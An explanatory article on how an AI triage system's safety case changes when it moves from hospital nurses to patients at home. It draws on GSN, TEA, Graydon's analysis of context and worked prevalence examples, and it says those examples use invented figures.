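# How the deployment setting changes the safety argument for an AI system: hospital staff and patients at home

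## What is a safety argument, and what is its context?

A safety argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A safety case is that argument together with its evidence, and its owners keep it up to date throughout the system's life. Nuclear operators, railways and makers of military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, and developers of AI systems have begun to write them too. A safety case is one type of assurance case. Other assurance cases may argue for properties such as fairness or security.

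An AI system that suggests how urgently a sick person needs care could be used by hospital nurses, who have training, colleagues and the patient in front of them, or by the sick person at home with a phone. Even if the software is identical, an argument that convinces a reviewer it is safe in the hospital may give little reason to trust it in the home. How much the safety argument differs between the two settings matters in practice to anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system.

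A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-56. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The wording varies slightly between sources. The list of definitions in the 2007 issue has "a given operating environment", and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard as requiring safety in "a specific operating environment". All three wordings include the environment, so an argument that a system is safe in general does not meet the definition.

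The 2007 issue also included the application and the operating environment in its definition of "safe", so a system could be safe only for a particular use in a particular place. The current definition of "safe" is shorter (freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm), but the definition of a safety case still includes both conditions. The Ministry of Defence allows a "system" to include personnel and procedures as well as equipment. A nurse who checks an AI's suggestions can therefore be part of the system, and on that reading a hospital that replaces the nurse with a patient has changed the system, even if the software is identical.

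"Context-free safety is impossible to argue," wrote Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He invited readers to try it with a house brick. A brick hardly needs a safety argument when it is in a garden wall, but it does when it is on the edge of a scaffold. Kelly reasoned that almost any system can be unsafe if people use it in an inappropriate or unexpected way, so whoever writes the safety case has to set the limits within which the argument applies. According to a note in the current defence standard, even a perfectly normal function can produce hazardous behaviour once the system moves to a new environment.

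### From reactors to software

Several industries introduced safety cases after major accidents. Habli and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the roots of the practice to the 1950s. The offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham disaster of 1988. The most recent addition is high-rise residential buildings in Britain, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

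Kelly points out that safety standards existed before the Piper Alpha and Clapham accidents, and nobody had been wholly ignorant of safety. But the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly. Until then, regulators had mostly written detailed rules, and an operator who followed them could claim to be safe. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that the system meets it. The rationale is that operators know their own technology best, and that detailed rules become outdated in an industry that changes fast. These reasons also make the approach appealing to people working on AI.

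Early safety cases were mostly prose, often badly written. Kelly had reviewed some that contained hundreds of pages of failure tables but barely explained how the tables related to safety, so readers had to guess at the argument. In the early 1990s, his colleagues at York started drawing arguments as diagrams. They first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments directly, but engineers in industry needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. The diagrams became Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis (some references give 1999) clearly defined the symbols and provided a step-by-step method. Adelard, a firm that sells software for drawing these diagrams, later reported that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

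The wide use of safety cases is weak evidence that they work. Habli and colleagues favour them, but concede that critics have a point about the lack of robust evidence for their effectiveness, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. The review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

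### A small argument in words

Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI system for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The system reads a patient's symptoms and suggests how soon someone should see them. The hospital's top claim might be that the system is "acceptably safe for triage in our emergency department." A claim is a statement that needs support and could conceivably be wrong.

The hospital now needs a strategy, which is a way of breaking the top claim into smaller ones. A common strategy is to go through the hazards one at a time. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, and the obvious one here is an emergency that the system wrongly judges minor. The hospital might address it with two smaller claims, that the system rates at least 98 in every 100 true emergencies as urgent (the figure is invented) and that a nurse reviews every suggestion before anyone acts on it.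 The nurse's review is a control, meaning a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm.

The lowest-level claims in the argument rest directly on evidence. The hospital could support the first of these claims with test results on past cases, and the second with an audit of its records showing how often nurses looked at a suggestion and overruled it. Kelly held that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that the argument is needed to explain how the evidence supports the claims.

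Three more elements sit alongside the claims and the strategy:

- The context states what the top claim covers: version 2.1 of the system, in the hands of trained triage nurses, in this department.
- An assumption is something the hospital takes as true without offering evidence, for example that nurses have enough time to read the patient's notes before they accept a suggestion. Writing it down gives a reviewer something to object to.
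- A justification explains a choice. The hospital might say that it argued hazard by hazard because its safety policy prescribes that method.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each of these elements its own symbol. Claims are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms, and references to evidence are circles. Assumptions and justifications are ovals marked A and J respectively. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach context. The standard forbids loops, so a claim cannot indirectly support itself.

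A writer who draws two smaller claims under a larger one is asserting that if both are true, the larger one is true as well. In the triage example, that is a strong assertion. The system could catch 98% of emergencies, and a nurse could glance at every suggestion, but the nurses could still fail to notice the 2% that the system missed. The diagram lets readers see this step and challenge it, but doesn't establish that the step is sound.

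According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, "Claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context." A context attached to a claim also applies to everything beneath that claim, and nothing there may contradict it. If the hospital's context specifies trained triage nurses as the reviewers, no smaller claim can rely on a receptionist doing the review. Assumptions also apply to everything beneath them, whereas a justification applies only where it is attached. Contexts and assumptions can look alike, and specialists disagree about exactly what a context element means. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a context fixes what the claim is about, while an assumption is a statement that could turn out to be false and that nobody has yet shown to be true.

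The context is also only a written description of the setting, and it may describe the real department well or badly, for instance when two nurses are off sick at three in the morning. The Ministry of Defence plans for such a mismatch by requiring contractors who support a system in service to revisit its safety case when their records show people operating it outside its declared limits.

### The hospital and the home

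The contrast between hospital staff and patients at home comes from teaching material. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has developed Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method and online platform for building assurance cases. In TEA, the top claim is a "goal claim" and the smaller ones are "property claims", while in GSN they are all "goals".

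*Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, an introductory tutorial from the Alan Turing Institute, illustrates context by comparing an AI system that patients use at home through a smartphone app with one that trained healthcare professionals use in a hospital. The institute says developers should not design the two in the same way, because a hospital is a much more constrained and regulated place than a home. It also says that without this context it would be impossible to evaluate the argument's claims or judge whether the evidence is sufficient and strong.

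The tutorial's running example shows why a claim can't be judged without its context. The example's goal claim is about whether an AI system is explainable, and the institute first asks who the explanation is for, experts or lay people. Until someone answers, the claim has no definite meaning and no evidence can count for or against it. If 50 doctors in a survey found the system's explanations clear, that would be decent evidence that the system is explainable to doctors, but almost none that it is explainable to their patients. Similarly, the claim that a system is "safe enough" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who it is safe enough for.

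"Impossible" is too strong for some of the smaller claims. Two of the example claims in the TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* are that the system encrypts stored user data by a named method and that it answers 99% of requests in under 200 milliseconds. An engineer can check either claim without knowing who is using the system. But without knowing that, the engineer cannot work out whether 200 milliseconds matters to anybody's safety, or whether claims like these add up to a safe system. So the institute's reasoning holds for the goal claim and for the step from the smaller claims to it, and a safety argument depends on both.

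The guide also uses an example from aviation, where nobody can vouch for the safety of an aircraft without specifying who will fly it, in what airspace and in what weather. It then sorts context into five kinds, which the table applies to the triage system. Several of the hospital entries adapt the guide's examples, and the rest are illustrations.

| Kind of context | What it fixes | In the hospital | At home |
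|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Who uses the system, and how | Nurses who have completed a two-day course; a nurse reviews each suggestion before anyone acts | A patient or family carer without training, who acts on the suggestion alone |
| Environmental | Where, and under what conditions | An emergency department with colleagues and equipment at hand, on an internal network | Any room at any hour, perhaps with a weak connection and nobody else there |
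| Technical | Version, hardware and links to other systems | Version 2.1 on hospital computers, with access to patient records | Version 2.1 on the user's own phone, working from whatever the user types |
| Regulatory | Which rules and standards apply | Data-protection law, health-service regulation and the hospital's own policies | Data-protection law and the rules for health apps, with no hospital policy behind them |
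| Temporal | How long the assurance lasts | Until the next major version, which the hospital installs when it is ready | Until the next major version, which users install at different times or never |

The two columns differ least in the technical row, which is also the row a developer knows best. The other four rows depend on people, places, institutions and dates over which the developer may have little control, so it is tempting to fill in the technical details carefully and leave the rest vague.

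In the guide, a writer can attach context to a claim or a strategy but not directly to evidence, so a test result gets its context from the claim it supports. The TEA Platform's *Glossary* gives three measures of the quality of evidence: its relevance to the claim, the reliability of its source, and its sufficiency. A carefully run test on hospital cases is just as reliable when somebody cites it in an argument about the home, but it may be much less relevant, and its sufficiency has to be judged again.

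The same point holds for machines that can hurt people directly. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, imagine one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers would limit the force it can apply on contact and take particular care over the integrity of its control software. In a factory the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before anyone starts work on it and switch it back on from a safe distance. McDermid and colleagues use the example to defend the traditional practice of assessing a product where it will be used, in contrast to much recent work on general-purpose AI models. A factory safety argument backed by years of maintenance records showing that the cut-off works would not show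 that the robot is safe for a care-home resident who stumbles against its arm.

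## What changes in the argument when hospital staff are replaced by patients at home?

In an invented example, an AI system reads a person's symptoms and vital signs (such as pulse, temperature and blood pressure) and rates the case as urgent or not urgent. A hospital runs it on a ward, where nurses enter the readings and see the rating. The developer also offers the same model as a phone app for people who own a thermometer and a blood pressure cuff.

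The difference between the two safety arguments depends first on where the developer draws the system's boundary. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, which gives guidance on healthcare AI, most developers have drawn it tightly around the algorithm. A breast-screening tool, for example, is then a system that takes in mammograms and outputs a likelihood of cancer. With this boundary, the ward system and the phone app are one system with one test score, so a single safety argument would seem to cover both. If the system includes the people around the algorithm, as the Ministry of Defence allows, the ward and the home need separate arguments.

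With the wider boundary, the two arguments might look like this:

| Part of the argument | On the ward | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system is acceptably safe for spotting urgent illness in adult inpatients when this ward's trained nurses use it | The app is acceptably safe for helping adults without medical training decide whether to seek urgent care |
| Main hazards | A nurse accepts a wrong "not urgent" and calls the doctor late; false alarms pull staff away from sicker patients | A sick person accepts a wrong "not urgent" and stays in bed; a user mistypes a reading; nobody acts on a correct alarm; false alarms send well people to hospital |
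| Controls | The nurse's own judgement; fresh observations every few hours; a doctor on call | Checks for implausible readings; a prompt to measure again later; automatic handover to a telephone nurse |
| Requirements | Show the readings behind each rating; let staff go back to paper charts at once | Use plain wording; work on old phones with a weak signal; err towards "urgent" when readings are missing |
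| Evidence needed | Accuracy on inpatients like these; audits of how often nurses overrule a rating; a rehearsal of the switch to paper | Accuracy on people who would really open the app, from readings they took themselves; trials with lay users at home; follow-up of users whom the app rated "not urgent" |

### One person doing four jobs

Patients measure blood pressure less well than ward nurses, who have taken thousands of readings with equipment that the hospital maintains. In *The reliability of patient blood pressure self-assessments*, Nessler, Krztoń-Królewiecka and colleagues (2023) filmed 100 people with high blood pressure in Kraków while they measured themselves with their own devices. The median patient made three mistakes. About three-quarters put the cuff in the wrong place, and 70% sat without back support. Their systolic readings (the higher of the two numbers) were about 8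 mmHg above those a researcher took a few minutes later, and the gap varied widely between patients.

Nervousness may explain some of that gap. But the participants were experienced users, diagnosed 12 years earlier on average, and the study excluded anyone with cognitive or visual problems. Someone with a high fever who bought a cuff last week could easily do worse. A reading that is too high also doesn't always make the app more cautious, because a sharp fall in blood pressure can be a sign of serious illness and 8 extra points could hide it.

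The person reading the rating also changes. A nurse can check a "not urgent" rating against how the patient looks, whereas a patient at home may take it as a diagnosis. *Design Considerations for Devices Intended for Home Use* (2014), from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, advises manufacturers to expect users who are anxious, have had little training or cannot take in several warnings at once. The FDA generally considers labels alone too weak a control for the home, because people ignore them or find them confusing, and it prefers manufacturers to design the risk out. Small print under the rating, such as "do not rely on this app in an emergency", would therefore add very little to the safety argument for home use, though a developer might be tempted to present it as a control.

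Even a correct alarm can go unheard at home if the television is on or the user is hard of hearing. The FDA recommends that alarms use at least two of sight, sound and touch.

The FDA defines a professional healthcare facility as a place where medically trained staff are continually available to oversee the device. A home-use device is one that its maker intends for use anywhere other than such a facility or a clinical laboratory. This covers devices for offices, schools and vehicles, as well as devices intended for both homes and hospitals, so the invented system would be a home-use device even if hospitals bought nearly every copy.

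The most awkward difference is that one person tends to do all these jobs at home. McDermid and colleagues describe how safety engineers try to ensure that no single failure can cause a hazard, and look for common causes, which are single events, such as a flood, that disable several protections together. On the ward, somebody other than the sick patient takes the readings. At home, the patient may take the readings, type them in, interpret the rating and decide whether to go to hospital, and an infection that leaves them confused can spoil all four steps. A developer might therefore show four separate controls in the home argument when there is really only one. The FDA notes that many home devices need a care partner to help operate them and watch the patient. If the developer relies on a care partner, they have to state this in the argument's context, and the argument no longer covers people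 who live alone.

### Finding out about a mistake

On the ward, a nurse takes another set of readings a few hours later, so the hospital has a record of both the system's rating and what happened to the patient afterwards. The developer of a home app may never learn what happened to a user. If a user gets worse and dies, or goes to a hospital whose staff have never heard of the app, the developer's logs look the same as if the user had felt better and closed the app.

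Telephone triage offers a parallel. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults in the north of England who rang NHS 111, the health service's advice line, in the spring of 2020. Call handlers without clinical training took each caller through questions from decision-support software and could pass the call to a nurse or paramedic. The researchers could count the missed cases only by linking the call records to hospital and death records. They found 310 people who died or needed organ support within 30 days although the line had advised them to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment. Some of the 310 were probably only mildly ill when they rang, since 44% of all the serious outcomes came more than a week after the first call.

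The same records contained a warning sign that an app could use. Among the callers who became seriously ill, those who had contacted the line three or more times had about four times the odds of having been under-triaged at the first call. The estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 9.7), and the under-triage may partly explain the repeat calls, because people who are told to stay at home are more likely to need to ring again. The developer could still use repeat contact as a safety control by passing anyone who opens the app a third time in the same illness to a nurse, whatever the app's rating.

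User satisfaction is a poor substitute for this kind of follow-up. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But a person with early sepsis who reads "not urgent" may also find the answer helpful until their condition worsens.

Stopping the system is also harder at home. A senior nurse who distrusts the ratings can return the ward to paper charts within an hour. A home user can delete their own copy of the app, but only the developer, or perhaps an app store or regulator, can withdraw it for everyone, and they first have to learn that something is wrong. If the app works offline, old copies may keep giving ratings even after it is withdrawn. The safety argument for home use therefore needs to claim that the app can be switched off remotely, with evidence that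 this works on phones that haven't been updated.

### From a wrong rating to harm

An AI error harms someone only at the end of a chain. The person has to be seriously ill, the system has to rate them "not urgent", nobody else notices in time, and the delay makes them worse. For the first three links, the number of people whom everyone misses is

users × share seriously ill × (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − share of misses that others catch).

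Sensitivity is the proportion of seriously ill people whom the system rates urgent. Specificity is the proportion of everyone else whom it rates not urgent. Suppose both are 90% in both settings. Suppose also that 20% of ward patients are seriously ill but only 1% of home users, and that other people catch 80% of the system's misses on the ward and 20% at home. All these figures are invented, and whether ward staff really do catch that many is a separate question. For every 1,000 people, they give:

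| Per 1,000 people | Ward | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 9 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 69% | 8% |
| Seriously ill people the system misses | 20 | 1 |
| Of those, caught by somebody else | 16 | 0.2 |
| Uncaught | 4 | 0.8 |
| Uncaught, as a share of the seriously ill | 2% | 8% |

The software performs equally well in both columns, yet about two in three ward alarms are correct, compared with about one in twelve home alarms. Nearly all of the difference comes from how common serious illness is. At home there are 99 well people for every ill one, so a 10% error rate produces about ten false alarms for the well people and at most one correct alarm for the ill person. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* points out the same effect in tuberculosis testing, where, for a given sensitivity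 and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people get treatment.

Neither setting is safer on every measure. The home looks five times safer per user, with 0.8 uncaught cases per 1,000 compared with 4 on the ward. But it is four times more dangerous for someone who is ill, because 8% of cases go uncaught at home, compared with 2% on the ward. An app can also spread to far more people than a ward system can. A million home users would produce 800 uncaught cases, as many as 200,000 ward patients would.

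A developer could therefore make either system pass or fail by choosing how to word the top claim. "Fewer than one user in 1,000 has an emergency that everyone misses" is true at home and false on the ward. If everyone acts on a correct alarm, "At least 95% of seriously ill users get help in time" is true on the ward but not at home. The second wording is the better test of a triage system, because the rate per user can fall without making anyone safer. It would halve if another million healthy people downloaded the app. The total number of missed emergencies still matters to a regulator deciding how much scrutiny the app deserves.

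With so little help from bystanders at home, the app would need a sensitivity of 97.5% to leave only 2% of seriously ill users uncaught, as on the ward. For its alarms to be right as often as the ward's, it would need a specificity of about 99.6%. These requirements conflict, because the usual way to miss fewer cases is to raise the alarm more readily, which also produces more false alarms. The developer would probably have to give up on the specificity target and make false alarms less disruptive, for example by having users who get an alarm speak to a telephone nurse before they set off for hospital. If a million users each checked once, the nurses would have 108,000 calls to answer, 99,000 of them false alarms.

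The NHS 111 service did worse on the same measures, so these numbers may not be too pessimistic. About 3% of callers became seriously ill, and Marincowitz and colleagues put the sensitivity of the first call at 74% and its specificity at 62%. Of the callers given an urgent response, 5.6% turned out to be seriously ill. They still judged the service comparable to other methods of urgent triage.

The last factor is how much harm a delay causes. On the ward, a nurse may correct a missed case at the next round, but at home it may go uncorrected until the person collapses. If one in ten uncaught cases on the ward led to lasting harm, and one in two at home, both settings would have 0.4 people harmed per 1,000. Nobody could tell from the AI's test score which setting was safer.

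### Different people, different accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity often shift in practice when the users change, so keeping both at 90% is the least realistic part of the example. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. A test is most likely to misjudge people who are close to the cut-off. On a ward, many of the seriously ill are well past it, with several bad readings at once. At home, more of the seriously ill are in the early hours of an illness and only just past the cut-off, so the test misses more of them. Most healthy people at home are nowhere near the cut-off, whereas ward patients who are not emergencies are still fairly sick and so closer to it. A test that moves from a sicker population to a healthier one will therefore typically lose sensitivity and gain specificity.

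The effect can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One report compared hospital patients who had the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another tested people from the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first report's figures and a 50% chance based on the second's.

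Suppose the invented app's sensitivity fell to 75% at home and its specificity rose to 94%. Its alarms would be right slightly more often, 11% of the time, but 20% of seriously ill users would go uncaught, raising the number of uncaught cases from 800 to 2,000 per million. A developer who tracked only how often the alarms were right would think the app had improved.

Sensitivity and specificity may not shift in the expected direction when patients use the system at home. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which accuracy varied significantly with prevalence in only about a third. Badly placed cuffs could also lower specificity, even though a healthier population should raise it. The developer has to measure both figures on home users, with readings they take themselves.

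"Hospital" and "home" are crude labels. In the NHS 111 study, 3% of callers died or needed organ support. *Prognostic accuracy of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19* reports a rate of 17.6% among people whom ambulance crews attended for suspected COVID-19 in much the same region and months. The paper tested scoring tools that researchers had previously validated only on hospital patients. Two of the tools, both based largely on vital signs, caught over 95% of serious cases among the ambulance patients, but only with lower alarm thresholds than previously recommended.

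Hospitals also differ from one another. *External validation of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19* found a serious outcome in 3.45% of suspected cases at South African emergency departments, and contrasts this with 22.1% in a British study. Much of the difference came from timing, since most of the South African patients fell ill after the deadlier early waves. But Britain also had a telephone line that kept milder cases at home, which South Africa lacked. A successful home app would have the same effect as the telephone line, leaving the hospital with a sicker mix of patients. Anyone who had written a safety argument for the hospital's own triage system would then need to recheck the figures in it.

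Homes vary just as much. In 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that alerts wearers to possible high blood pressure. Apple's own validation found that it misses about 59% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure and wrongly alerts about 8% of people without it. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) reports that researchers combined these rates with national survey data. They found that a wearer who gets an alert has a 47% chance of having high blood pressure if under 30 and an 81% chance if 60 or over, so a single average for home users would not describe either group accurately.

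### Safer than what?

Doctors usually judge a treatment by comparing it with what the disease would do untreated, as *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, an essay on medical ethics, argues. The calculations so far instead compare the app with a world in which somebody catches every emergency. Comparing the home app with what would happen to patients without it can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose the million home users live far from any clinic. Of the 10,000 who are seriously ill, 4,000 would wait too long if they relied on their own judgement. With the app, 800 would. One in five people who received a correct alarm might also ignore it, which is quite possible when eleven alarms in twelve are false. That would add 1,800 cases, but the total of 2,600 would still be well below 4,000. Home use therefore lowers the risk for this group, even though the risk to a seriously ill person is four times as high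 as on the ward. If the same million people already had a good telephone nurse service that would miss only 500 cases, using the app instead would leave at least 300 more people without help in time.

Some patients use AI because they can't see a doctor, and others use it instead of seeing one. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past month, 14% said they did so because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. However, 14% said the AI's advice had led them to skip a visit, and nobody knows how many of those visits mattered. Whether patients could otherwise see a doctor also depends heavily on income. Of the users in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned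 to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

Evidence that AI helps where care is scarce is still modest. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers across 40 health facilities. The service sends advice and appointment reminders, and its AI sorts incoming questions by urgency. About 86% get an automatic answer, and the rest go to trained staff, who reply to high-priority messages within a minute. Women at facilities that offered the service knew slightly more and sought slightly more routine care than other women in the trial (differences of 0.08 and 0.07 standard deviations). The researchers found no significant effect on seeking care after a danger sign, the outcome closest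 to the invented app's job. The trial was also too small to detect changes in health, and it can't separate the effects of the AI from those of the reminders.

Critics of the access argument concede that the need is real. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* calls the case for cheap, round-the-clock tools incomplete, because access to an unvalidated tool is not access to appropriate care. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, which broadly favours giving patients these tools, warns that poor care may be worse than none. In the invented example, the app would be worse than nothing if it reassured people who would otherwise have gone to hospital. To support a claim that the app is better than nothing, the developer therefore needs evidence about what people did before it existed.

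The right comparison for the app may be another use of the same money, rather than nothing. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* found no randomised evaluation in Africa in which an AI tool improved patients' health, and recommends weighing the cost of AI against wider use of proven low-technology measures. A health ministry with a fixed budget would want to compare the app with more nurses on the telephone line, but the app's developer has less reason to do so.

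For the ward, the natural comparison is the same ward without the system, where the same nurses use their existing charts. The hospital can specify this baseline in its argument and measure it before the system arrives. No single comparison works for patients at home, because some have a doctor and others don't. The developer could limit the top claim to people with no other care, but an app store can't check who they are. It is sounder to argue separately for users with and without a doctor, and to require that the app leave neither group worse off.

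The developer could also remove the "not urgent" rating, so that the app only directs people towards care. That would reduce the risk of discouraging someone from seeking care, though getting no alert can also reassure people. The Apple Watch feature only sends alerts, and the researchers who analysed it worry that wearers who get none will skip a proper check. According to the University of Utah, a wearer aged 60 or over who gets no alert has a 34% chance of having high blood pressure.

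## How does stating the context let a reviewer test the argument?

The developer of the ward system and the phone app could make the same main claim in both arguments, that the system is "acceptably safe for routine use". A reviewer then has to decide whether the argument is valid, which here means that its supporting claims, if true in the stated context, give good support to the conclusion, and whether there is sufficient evidence for those claims. A new setting can undermine the reasoning or the evidence even if the wording of the argument stays the same.

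The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives an example of reasoning that fails when the context changes. A car is travelling at 80 mph, so its driver is breaking the speed limit. This conclusion does not follow if the car is on a private road, but a reviewer who is told only the speed has no reason to object. Similarly, "the user checks every rating, so somebody will notice a missed emergency" is fairly good reasoning if the user is a nurse, but poor reasoning if the user is the person who is ill.

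### Three ways to read the same box

Specialists disagree about what an author asserts by adding a context element to a GSN argument. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, compared the notation's main reference works with how authors use context, and found that they conflict. Much of his analysis concerns an argument he had helped write three years earlier about an imaginary insulin pump.

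The pump argument's top claim is that the "insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use". Five smaller claims support it, each that the developer has dealt adequately with one hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, electric shock, infection, or an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The argument has four pieces of context: the pump's design documents, a list of credible hazards, a definition of "adequately safe" and "routine use", and details of the types of diabetic patient and the places where they will use the pump.

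Graydon describes three possible readings of a context element, using the definition of a control system as his example. For the pump's patients and places, they would be:

- A claim that somebody has to check. The author is asserting that the real patients and places match the description. If many of the pumps go to small children and the description covers only adults, the claim is false and the conclusion loses support.
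- An identification. The author is only saying which patients and places the argument is about. This can't be true or false, and a pump in anyone else's hands falls outside the argument.
- A pointer to a document. The author is telling readers where to find more detail. Nobody can say what this does to the argument, because readers could look up anything.

The hazard list in the pump argument is context that supports a claim, although under the GSN standard authors should not use context for such information, which appears to rule out reading context as a claim. Dealing with every hazard on the list makes a pump safe only if the list is complete, and the main argument does not include that claim anywhere else.

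The disagreement matters most when several people review a large argument in parts. Graydon imagines a reviewer who sees the hazard list near the top, takes it as an explanation of a term and so sees nothing to check. A colleague reviewing a lower branch takes the same list as a claim that it is correct and complete, and assumes that somebody has already checked it. So nobody checks it, and the pump could go into service with a serious hazard that its developer never addressed.

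Graydon describes the same problem for the place of use. One person treats a description of the operating conditions as a limit on the argument's scope, while another reads it as a fact that the review has confirmed. In the urgent-care example, the context might be "adults at home with a care partner". A clinical reviewer could reasonably take this to mean that the argument doesn't cover people who live alone, while a health service buying the app could just as reasonably conclude that somebody had checked whether its users have care partners. Graydon's reviewers are hypothetical, and he doesn't report a real accident caused by this confusion.

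### Context as definitions only

Graydon's remedy is to use context only to define terms. Each context element takes the form "term: meaning", and readers substitute the meaning for the term in every claim beneath it. An author may not give a term two competing definitions in the same part of the argument or define it circularly, and should avoid giving ordinary words special senses that would mislead people. Anything that has to be true for the argument to work goes elsewhere, normally into a claim with evidence.

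In his reworked pump argument, "insulin pump" means the device in the design document as the maker ships it to wholesalers, which excludes pumps that their owners have modified. "Routine use" means using the pump according to the user's guide to treat the conditions in the treatment guidelines. He splits the hazard list into a definition, which says that the identified hazards are the ones in the hazard log, and a new claim that the log contains all credible hazards. A reviewer can hardly mistake that claim for a definition, and the author has to find evidence for it.

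The same approach works for the urgent-care system. For the ward, the developer might define routine use as "trained nurses take the readings with hospital equipment, compare the rating with how the patient looks, and repeat the readings every few hours". For the app, the definition might be "adults without medical training take their own readings with their own equipment and decide alone what to do about the rating". The table shows what six claims from a ward argument mean under each definition.

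| Claim in the ward argument | Routine use by ward nurses | Routine use by patients at home |
|---|---|---|
| The readings are accurate in routine use | Maintenance and training records support it | Those records have no bearing on a patient's own cuff |
| The system rates most seriously ill people urgent in routine use | Tests on past inpatients support it | The tests covered different, mostly sicker people |
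| Someone other than the patient checks each rating in routine use | An audit supports it | False, because the user decides alone |
| A missed emergency comes to light at the next round | Observation records support it | There is no next round |
| The hazard log contains all credible hazards of routine use | A review with ward staff supports it | False until someone adds, for example, a correct alarm that the user ignores |
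| The software always gives the same rating for the same readings | Software tests support it | Still true, if the tests also pass on phones |

The claims fail for different reasons, and more data can fix only some of them. The claims about accuracy might be true at home, but the existing evidence doesn't show it. No study could support the claim that a second person checks each rating, because that claim contradicts the definition. The developer would have to add a control, such as a telephone nurse, and then change the definition to match.

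Deleting the false claims would not fix the argument either. The remaining claims would not cover what happens after the system misses an emergency, so they would no longer be enough to establish the top claim. A reviewer can find this flaw in the reasoning without any medical data by replacing the words "routine use" with their definition and rereading the argument.

A definition can also make the argument too narrow to be useful. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns reviewers about this, giving the example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays. Suppose the developer defines routine use at home as "use that follows the app's instructions", and the instructions explain how to sit, where to put the cuff and when to phone for help. Most of the claims then become easy to support. But most of the patients whom Nessler and colleagues filmed misplaced the cuff, so real use might rarely count as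 "routine". The argument could be valid and have excellent evidence, yet apply to very few of the people who open the app.

Graydon's advice against misleading terms should prevent this, since most people would take "routine use" to mean what users routinely do. But he defines routine use of the pump as use that follows the user's guide, which comes close to the same mistake. The reworked argument also drops the separate entry for patient types and places of use, so it now covers these only as far as the guide and the treatment guidelines mention them. To apply the remedy fully, the app's developer would also need to claim that most people who open the app use it as the definition describes, and support that claim by observing them.

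### A separate argument about confidence

The original pump argument, from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly, Graydon and colleagues, 2011), did require someone to check the description of patients and places, but not in the main safety argument. The paper proposed an "assured safety argument", made up of a safety argument about hazards and a separate confidence argument that gives reasons to believe the safety argument.

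In this approach, a person writing a safety argument who attaches context to a claim is asserting that the context is appropriate and trustworthy. A hazard list is appropriate if it suits this system, in this use and this place, and trustworthy if it is free from flaws. The writer marks the link between the claim and its context with a small black square, and uses the confidence argument to explain why a sceptical reader should accept that link. The writer marks and justifies inferences and evidence in the same way. Test results, for example, can be misleading if the testers tried the wrong version of the software or didn't follow the procedure.

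Hawkins and colleagues want the confidence argument to give grounds for believing the assertion, show that the authors have looked for gaps in what they know, and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable. They call these gaps "assurance deficits". A gap is something nobody has checked that might count against the assertion. Graydon describes the same method as listing defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument) and explaining why each one is implausible or acceptable.

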